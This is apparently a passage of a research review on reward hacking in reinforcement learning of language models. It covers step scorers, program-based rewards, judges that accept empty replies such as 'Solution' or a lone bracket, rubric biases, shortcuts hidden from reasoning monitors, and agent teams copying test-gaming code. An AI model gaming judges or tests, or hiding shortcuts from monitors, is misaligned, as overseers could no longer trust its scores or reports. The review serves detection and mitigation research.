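With the ordinary and ranking scorers, the reward rose quickly while accuracy fell, and the responses became long and repetitive. This did not happen with the conditional scorer. Its score of 43.3% on AIME 2024 is probably partly luck, since it is only 13 of 30 problems and fell to 10 problems when training also used reference answers. Excluding AIME 2024, the conditional scorer still leads training on reference answers by 3.2 points.

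The first, second and fourth rows are a fair comparison because Zhang and colleagues trained those scorers on the same data and base model. However, the comparison does not show that the link to the final answer prevented hacking. The long, repetitive responses suggest that extra steps earned extra reward under the ordinary scorers. The conditional formula rules this out simply because its rewards are never positive.

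The formula also gives a harmless opening sentence close to the highest possible reward, 0, because the sentence's h is close to 0. Nothing in the formula makes the policy go on to solve the problem.

Zhang and colleagues derive the reward from potential-based shaping but leave out the final drop in potential. Without reference answers, the total reward is therefore the logarithm of the scorer's estimate, and the policy can still gain by ending where that estimate is too high.

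They saw no reward hacking, but Gadetsky and colleagues had also trained the same policy model without hacking, using an unsupervised PRM. Qwen2.5-7B would be a harder test because it exploited both PRMs in that study.

### Scoring steps with a program

A more thorough fix is to replace the learned scorer with a program. *Verifiable Process Rewards for Agentic Reasoning* (Yuan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) does this for three puzzles in which each step is one action. In Sokoban, where a player pushes boxes onto targets, the program searches for the shortest solutions. In Sudoku, it uses the known solution and the numbers already on the board to choose which cell to fill. In Minesweeper, it calculates the probability of a mine in each cell from the visible clues alone.

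The program gives a reward of +1 for one of its preferred actions, 0 for any other acceptable action, and −1 for an illegal or unreadable one. In Sudoku, a wrong number also gets −1. The program scores only the action, so the wording of the policy's reasoning cannot raise the reward.

The training procedure also removes the incentive to undo progress and repeat it for more reward. If the rewards were added up, a Sokoban player could repeatedly walk away from a box and come back, earning +1 for each step in the right direction. Yuan and colleagues instead sample four candidate actions from the same position and compare their immediate rewards. Walking away earns 0 while a better candidate earns +1, so training discourages walking away. The game then continues from one of the best candidates.

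They trained Qwen3-4B separately on each puzzle. The figures are percentages of 500 test games solved:

| Policy | Sokoban | Sudoku | Minesweeper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 5.2 | 0.0 | 0.2 |
| Outcome reward | 12.2 | 29.0 | 4.2 |
| Program's score for each action | 28.4 | 80.6 | 32.6 |
| The program playing by itself | 100.0 | 100.0 | 78.6 |

The gains over the outcome reward are large, although the two methods used different amounts of computation. Part of the improvement comes from continuing with the best candidate and comparing actions from the same position. A version that used the program's scores without these features solved 22.6% of the Sokoban games, so the scores probably account for most of the gain there.

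Yuan and colleagues randomly swapped the scores +1 and 0 for some legal Sokoban moves. Success fell to 14.6% when they swapped 20% of the scores and to 16.8% when they swapped 40%, still above the 12.2% achieved with the outcome reward. These swaps tested tolerance of random noise, and the study did not test directly for reward hacking.

A program's scoring rule can also be too coarse. In Sokoban, it gives 0 both to a move that is slightly slower than the best one and to a legal move that traps a box against a wall and makes the puzzle unsolvable.

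Programs like these exist where an algorithm can find good actions from any position the policy reaches. For some other tasks, programs can check part of a step, such as Lean for formal proofs or a Python interpreter that reports errors in code. CoSIR's program can assign values to messages, but only within its artificial game. Much of what agents write to one another consists of plans in prose, objections from critics and summaries of web searches, and no comparable program exists for these.

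When an algorithm can already solve a task, training a language model on it is useful mainly if the skill carries over to other tasks. Yuan and colleagues found some evidence that it does. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base on mathematics and all three puzzles, then tested it in ALFWorld without further training. It completed 16.1% of the tasks, compared with 11.0% for a version that received only outcome rewards for the puzzles. On seven general reasoning tests, it averaged 52.8% and the other version averaged 51.3%.

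For customer service tasks, which have no such program, they used a stronger language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, to propose good actions. The policy, Qwen3-8B, earned reward when its tool calls matched these proposals exactly or its messages had a similar meaning. On 53 new retail tasks, it succeeded in 55.3% of attempts, compared with 43.4% after training on outcomes. In telecom support, which was not in its training, it succeeded in 22.5%, barely more than the untrained model's 20.2%. This version extends the method to more ordinary work, but a language model again decides what counts as a good step, so the policy could again learn to exploit that model's errors.

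Scoring an agent's written reasoning can also teach the policy to hide shortcuts instead of avoiding them. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Google, October 2026) reports that a penalty accidentally applied to a model's reasoning reduced openly discussed shortcuts by 61%, while the share taken without mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

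## Reward hacking of answer judges

An answer judge has an easier job than a step scorer because it evaluates one result and can often compare it with a stored answer, but it may still accept a reply that contains no answer. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, noticed this when one of their training runs collapsed. The policy had stopped solving problems and instead wrote replies of fewer than 30 tokens, such as "Solution" or "Thought process:". The judge, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, kept accepting these replies even though its input included the reference answer.

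### Answers with no content

Zhao and colleagues then tested a range of judges on ten such replies, from a blank space or a colon to "Let's solve this problem step by step." None of the replies contains an answer, so every acceptance is a false positive. The table gives false-positive rates in percent over five sets of questions. The last column is the highest rate for any one reply on any one set.

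| Judge | Average | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 80.6 | 95.1 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8 | 90.9 |
| GPT-4o | 14.6 | 53.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.6 | 31.0 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4 | 57.7 |
| OpenAI o1 | 6.0 | 37.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, trained as a judge | 1.1 | 11.5 |
| Master-RM 7B, the proposed remedy | 0.1 | 2.9 |

Among the Qwen2.5 judges, the 7B and 14B models had low false-positive rates and agreed well with GPT-4o, but the false-positive rate rose again at 32B and 72B. A large judge that reads the question may solve it and then compare its own answer, instead of the policy's, with the reference. That would explain why removing the question from the judge's input cut the 72B model's rate on GSM8K from 87.6% to 0%. On general reasoning questions, the same change cut the rate only from 62.3% to 50.1%, and judges often need the question to interpret those answers. Having the judge reason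 first and taking the majority of five verdicts was also unreliable as a defence, since it lowered the 72B model's average rate to 50.9% but raised the 7B model's to 40.4%.

To build Master-RM, Zhao and colleagues took 20,000 model-written solutions, kept only the first sentence of each, and labelled these fragments wrong. They then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on the fragments and 160,000 ordinary judgements. The ordinary judgements alone had already reduced the average rate from 12.6% to 1.1%, so most of the improvement came from ordinary judge training. The fragments mainly removed the remaining weak spots. Agreement with human verdicts stayed about the same. *Checking the Checkers* points out that the test was entirely offline. It used ten replies chosen in advance, and no policy was trained against Master-RM, so it can't show what a policy would find.

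### Which loophole a policy finds first

Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, try to predict this before training starts. GRPO can reinforce a pattern only when the policy writes it and the judge accepts it. They therefore multiply the two frequencies and call the result the pattern's exposure:

exposure = N × p × FPR

N is the number of responses per update, p is the share of the starting policy's responses that consist of the pattern, and FPR is the judge's false-positive rate for the pattern. The exposure is the expected number of undeserved rewards the judge gives the pattern per update at the start of training.

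Here is an invented case with 256 responses per update:

| | "The answer is correct." | A lone bracket |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the policy's responses | 2% | 0.5% |
| Share that the judge accepts | 60% | 90% |
| Written per update | 5.1 | 1.3 |
| Accepted per update (exposure) | 3.1 | 1.2 |

The policy is likely to exploit the bare claim first because it earns reward almost three times as fast as the bracket, even though the bracket would look more dangerous in a test of the judge alone.

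#### The experiment

Lyu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on mathematics problems with whole-number answers, using only a judge's verdict as the reward. They studied 14 kinds of empty answer, including stray symbols, claims of correctness and fake system messages. They submitted one typical string of each kind for 471 problems to measure each judge's false-positive rates.

The untrained policy almost never wrote such answers, with only 19 of its 174,760 responses falling into any of the 14 categories. Lyu and colleagues therefore planted the patterns before reinforcement learning by fine-tuning the policy on 2,000 of its own correct answers, some replaced by the empty strings. Each pattern made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4.0% of the examples, and the shares rotated across three starting policies. This made each pattern rare in one policy and common in another without changing a given judge's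 false-positive rate for it.

The 36 main runs used seven judges. Four judges each scored six runs, three on hard problems and three on easy ones. The other three each scored three runs on hard problems, and the last three runs were controls with nothing planted. A pattern counted as exploited when its accepted wrong answers, as a share of test outputs, rose by at least five percentage points in two consecutive evaluations.

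In all 12 runs where the policy exploited the judge, it first exploited the pattern with the highest exposure. That pattern had the highest false-positive rate in only six of these runs and was the most frequent in only two. In five runs, it ranked highest on neither factor.

These 12 runs share three starting policies, so they are not 12 independent tests. A second experiment used six new starting policies, which makes its tests more independent. Lyu and colleagues planted just two patterns in each policy, chosen so that the prediction from exposure conflicted with the prediction from either the false-positive rate or the frequency, and recorded their predictions before training. Exposure correctly predicted which pattern was exploited first in all six.

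Exposure improves less on the false-positive rate alone when predicting whether the policy will exploit a pattern at all. In the runs with the first four judges, a randomly chosen exploited pattern has higher exposure than a randomly chosen unexploited one 97.4% of the time, and a higher false-positive rate 93.7% of the time.

Exposure also predicted when the first exploit would appear. The update number was roughly 280 divided by the exposure. For the claim in the example, that would be about update 90.

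#### Hard problems and later takeovers

All 12 cases occurred on hard problems, which the original policy had solved once or twice in eight attempts. None occurred on easy problems, which it had solved five to seven times. One reason is that GRPO gives a rare success a large advantage, here about 2.6 times the advantage on easy problems. The other is that a pattern is reinforced only if the judge accepts it more often than the rest of the group. The vulnerable judges accepted about 20% of all responses to hard problems and more than 60% of those to easy ones. If they accepted the claim in the example 60% of the time, its acceptance rate would be far above average on hard problems and slightly below average on easy ones.

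The same comparison explains why one exploit can replace another. Once most answers in a group contain the claim, the group's average acceptance approaches 60%. The bracket is accepted 90% of the time, so it now beats the average whenever the policy still writes it. Lyu and colleagues saw a second exploit in six runs, and each time the judge accepted it more often than the first. The false-positive rate therefore predicts later exploits better than the first one, which it predicts poorly.

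#### The more accurate judge

A judge that is more accurate on ordinary answers can still be easier to exploit. R1-Distill-Verifier-1.5B, a fine-tuned version of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, was 97.9% accurate on the policy's normal answers, compared with 93.3% for the original model. Yet the policy exploited the fine-tuned judge in all three runs on hard problems and the original in only one. The fine-tuned judge accepted a lone "{" on 63% of problems, compared with 13% for the original. The accuracy test contained only ordinary attempts at a solution, so it could not reveal this difference.

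Newer judges vary just as much. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B accepted the lone "{" on 84.7% of problems, while Qwen3.8-27B accepted each of the 14 strings on at most 1.5% of problems. The smallest judge, xVerify with 0.5 billion parameters, accepted each string on at most 0.4%, and no policy exploited it.

#### Limits of the prediction

The evidence comes from one small policy, one type of problem and runs of 300 updates. In the main runs, planted strings replaced about a quarter of the fine-tuning examples, far more than a developer would have by accident. The second experiment used only 3% to 3.8%, but these were also planted deliberately. The controls without planted patterns showed no exploitation, because the policy rarely wrote an empty answer.

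Exposure therefore predicts which of several known patterns will become dominant once the policy writes them. It can't predict a pattern that nobody has listed, and a larger policy may find one. Zhao and colleagues' policy arrived at empty answers without anyone planting them. Many ordinary solutions begin with a phrase like "Thought process:", so the policy only had to learn to stop after the opening phrase.

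### Rubrics as rewards

Tasks such as medical advice have no single correct answer to compare with, so developers often give the judge a rubric. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, studied how a policy finds a judge's biases in this setting. Real biases are hard to separate from one another, so they added artificial ones:

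reward = rubric score + 0.5 × bonus

The bonus is 1 if the response has a certain feature and 0 otherwise. The rubric score still shows whether the work itself improves. They trained Qwen3-4B on two tasks, instruction following and medical advice, with four features each: certain words, a fixed layout, blessings for the user, and self-praise. The policy learned to exploit six of the eight bonuses:

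| Task | Feature | Odds ratio | Hacking began at update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | Blessings | 1.02 | 68 |
| Medical advice | Certain words | 0.91 | 91 |
| Medical advice | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 |
| Instruction following | Certain words | 1.09 | 116 |
| Instruction following | Fixed layout | 0.86 | 301 |
| Instruction following | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |

An odds ratio above 1 means that the feature was more common in successful than in unsuccessful responses during the first 60 updates. Within each task, the policy exploited a feature sooner if the feature tended to appear in successful responses. Wang and colleagues suggest that training reinforces such a feature along with the successful responses that contain it, but works against a feature that appears mostly in unsuccessful ones. There were only six runs, but the pattern agrees with Lyu and colleagues' finding that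 the policy's tendencies matter as much as the judge's flaws.

Self-praise was the slowest exploit to appear and did the most harm. The untrained model scored 42.8 on HealthBench, a benchmark of medical conversations. It scored 47.4 after training without a bonus and 36.1 after training with the self-praise bonus.

A better judge would remove such biases but not the gaps in the rubric. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) separates the two by having strong judges compare responses with and without the rubric. The judges preferred the trained policy when they used the rubric, but the untrained model when they didn't. The policy had gained mostly on criteria that check for the presence of something, which it can satisfy by adding material. *Checking the Checkers* reports that even when the policy was trained with a strong judge, judges without the rubric favoured the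 untrained model on 78.4% of prompts.

### A judge inside an agent-improvement loop

Optimisation can exploit a judge without changing any weights. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes months of work with systems in which a language model rewrites the prompt of an agent or a judge, and a program keeps the versions that score best. The agents reviewed contracts and legal compliance, and one of the judges rated software code.

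Wahi tuned the code judge's prompt on 15 directories of code until it gave exactly the same score as human experts on 80% of them. On the full set of 54 directories, agreement was 51.9%. This second figure includes agreement with a model's labels, because only 15 of the 54 directories have human scores and a model calibrated on those 15 labelled the other 39. If the 15 tuning directories are the ones with human scores, as they seem to be, the judge matched the scores on 12 of them and on only 16 of the other 39 (41%). Errors in the model's labels may explain some of this drop, but its size still suggests that the prompt had overfitted to its small tuning set.

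The loop also found errors in the program around the judge. One rewrite replaced the judge's entire rubric with a placeholder. The judge then returned text without scores, and the program silently filled in 3 out of 5 for every score. Since most human scores were near the middle, the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92, and the program selected the broken prompt as the best. In another case, the optimiser filled an agent's explanations with vocabulary that the judge favoured. Their pass rate rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, although the agent did not identify problems any more precisely.

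Rewriting the code judge's rubric four times brought no lasting improvement. The only clear gain came from asking for the explanation before the score, which let the explanation inform the score and raised agreement from 42.6% to 51.9%.

### Which errors training tolerates

*Checking the Checkers* reviews 58 studies of such errors and sorts them by whether the policy can produce them on purpose. The table gives one result for each kind:

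| Error | Example | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Random | Flipped rewards for 40% of the questions | 72.0% on MATH-500, against 75.9% without flips |
| Outside the policy's control | Incomplete tests that accept some wrong programs | Higher reward in training, no change in accuracy on new problems |
| Wrong reference answers | The model's own mistakes as references | 1.5 points lost with 10% wrong references, 9.8 with 100% |
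| Under the policy's control | Acceptance of wrong answers that use the keyword "python" | 0.6% correct, against 85.6% with an accurate check |

As with CoMAS, random errors multiply the training signal by the difference between the rates at which right and wrong answers are rewarded. Flipping 40% of the rewards leaves a difference of 0.2, which still favours right answers. At 50% the difference is zero, and the policy learns nothing. How much error training tolerates depends on the model and on how the errors are distributed. Llama 3.1 8B collapsed when 30% of the rewards were flipped, and in another study, flipping the rewards of 10% of individual responses lowered performance by 3.0 to 4.7 points.

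An initially rare false positive can do more damage than a common random one if the policy can exploit it, because training makes exploitable errors more frequent. For this to happen, the policy has to find the trigger, and the trigger has to increase its reward. In the study in the last row of the table, the policy did not exploit a trigger that worked only half the time. Lyu and colleagues' comparison with the group average would explain this, since a trigger does not help a policy whose honest answers succeed more often than the trigger does.

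Wrongly rejecting correct answers is usually less dangerous than accepting wrong ones, since it withholds reward from good answers without rewarding bad ones. It can still have odd effects, as when one checker rejected answers in English and the policy learned to reply in Chinese.

The review's conclusions rest on a narrow range of models. Of the 46 studies that trained a policy, 44 used a Qwen model, and most used mathematics problems.

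### Remedies and their costs

A rule-based filter rejects answers that match a known pattern before the judge reads them. It takes almost no compute, and persuasive wording doesn't affect it. However, like the format check in ScalePRM, it stops only the patterns its developers listed. In two of Lyu and colleagues' runs, a filter blocked the first pattern that the policy had exploited in an earlier run. The policy exploited a different pattern instead, and its first exploit came only 10 and 20 updates later than in the earlier run.

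Wahi combines filters with other checks and lets a rule's rejection override a judge's approval. In about 50 rounds of prompt improvement, these checks stopped or reversed 13 changes. Six of those changes had passed both the rules and the judge, and their problems appeared only when the agent reran its full set of tests. One of these had lowered the success rate from 88.9% to 33.3%. In the one run with full records, diagnosing a problem, drafting a change and judging it used about 15,000 tokens, while the tests used about 45 million.

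An audit before training measures how often the judge accepts each known pattern and how often the policy produces it. Lyu and colleagues needed 4,000 responses from each starting policy, about 5% of what one training run generates. The results show which pattern to filter first, but the audit covers only the starting policy, and its list of patterns is never complete. Retraining the judge on the known patterns can also miss others. *Checking the Checkers* describes a study in which retraining prevented all eight collapses seen with the original judge, yet a new search found strings that the retrained judges accepted 9% to 31% of the time.

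Researchers can detect reward hacking by comparing some responses with reference answers during training, without using the results in the reward. If the judge's scores rise but the share of correct answers doesn't, the policy is probably exploiting the judge. This check takes little computation but requires trustworthy answers for at least a sample of problems. For tasks without them, *Rubric Dropout* (2026) uses a stronger judge from a different model family. Every 20 updates, both judges mark the same responses to unfamiliar prompts, and the researchers track how many criteria the training judge marks as met but the stronger judge rejects. The stronger judge can also be wrong. In one study covered by *Checking the Checkers*, the policy's outputs also fooled the judge meant to provide the true score.

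Wahi's version of a hidden check is a test case that an agent can pass only by cheating. The idea came from an accident in which agents with file access found stored answers and passed all 47 cases in a set, including one whose expected answer was nonsense. Without file access, they passed 68.1%. A perfect score on a set with such a case now triggers an investigation. The check requires only one extra case per set, but an agent that cheats selectively could avoid detection.

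Accurate checks can also supply part of the reward if they are used often enough. In the experiments with artificial triggers, an accurate check at every tenth update was enough when the faulty check only stalled progress. Preventing a collapse required an accurate check at every second update, but the policy still kept producing the trigger.

Wang and colleagues built an agent that monitors training for reward hacking. It reads the training log, including prompts, responses and scores but not the separate bonus, and looks for features that spread over time. The agent detected hacking in all six runs and dated its start to within 20 updates on average. Simpler monitors that examined each update separately missed three of the six. All six runs contained hacking, so the comparison does not show how often the agent would raise a false alarm.

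Some developers penalise whatever a monitor flags. This makes the monitor part of the reward, so the policy can learn to avoid being flagged instead of learning to stop hacking. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, tested this with Qwen3-4B in coding, medical conversation and biography writing. A monitor's accuracy before training poorly predicted how useful it was during training. Monitors with random errors worked better than equally accurate ones whose errors followed a pattern, which agrees with the evidence on judges.

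Easier problems also reduced hacking. Without any monitor, the policy ended up hacking in every run on the hardest set of coding problems but in only 60% of runs on the easiest. Wong and colleagues conclude that no intervention fully removed hacking without some loss of performance. Their medical results come close to an exception, since an improved monitor reduced hacking to the level of a policy trained without the loophole, with no measured loss of performance.

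### How cheating spreads through a team

In a team, one agent's successful exploit can become part of another agent's input. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested this effect in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent had to solve a programming problem with one visible test that expected a wrong result. The instructions told agents not to treat test inputs specially and to report any task they could not complete. Agents could honestly report the faulty test or submit correct code that failed it, or they could cheat by writing code that returned the wrong result.

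When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, agents could read a file with their teammates' earlier code, marked "accepted" if it had passed the visible tests and "rejected" if it had not. Of the agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

This contrast probably overstates the effect, because accepted cheats appeared more often on problems that invite cheating. Vaid also ran a controlled version that varied only the number of accepted cheats in the file. A single visible cheat raised the cheating rate from 9% to 86% for GPT-4.1, from 17% to 58% for GPT-5.6 Terra, and from 44% to 96% for GPT-5.6 Luna. Luna's high starting rate probably comes from a sentence in the team instructions that told agents that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. When lone agents received that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated.

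Rejecting a cheat did not reliably stop later agents from cheating. In one experiment, a language model reviewed the code and approved only 1 of 172 cheats. The next agents read the cheats along with these verdicts, and 59 of the 172 still cheated. Every honest solution fails the faulty test, so even a rejected cheat shows an agent how to pass it. The label "accepted" also makes cheating seem permitted. When Vaid added a line stating that an audit had reversed the acceptance, the cheating rate fell from 96% to 68%.

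After seeing a cheat accepted, 70% of agents cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of agents that had not seen one. When a new agent took over with only written notes, the gap narrowed to 39% versus 32%. Cheating also spread through networks of 256 agents, each of which could see six neighbours' code. After one planted agent began to cheat, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour also cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

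Warnings from honest teammates reduced cheating if they came early. When agents could see one unlabelled cheat, 61 of 80 cheated without a warning, 12 after one warning and 2 after two. Once the cheat was marked as accepted in the record, 82% still cheated after a warning. Vaid therefore recommends marking work as accepted only after it passes hidden tests, and delivering warnings before that point.

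Most of the experiments used GPT-5.6 Luna and a planted first cheat. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat, so the effect does not occur in all models. There is less evidence from real deployments. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes a swarm of agents in which unwanted behaviour seems to have spread through a shared message board, but cautions that the agents probably found the board only because they were already looking for ways to cheat.

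Vaid's agents had fixed weights, so they learned only from the text in their context. A team in training could also learn through weight updates. An undeserved reward would change an agent's weights, while the record of accepted work would immediately change its teammates' behaviour. In Lyu and colleagues' terms, the record would make the exploit more frequent without changing the judge's false-positive rate. With GPT-4.1's figures, a single accepted cheat would multiply the exposure by more than nine.
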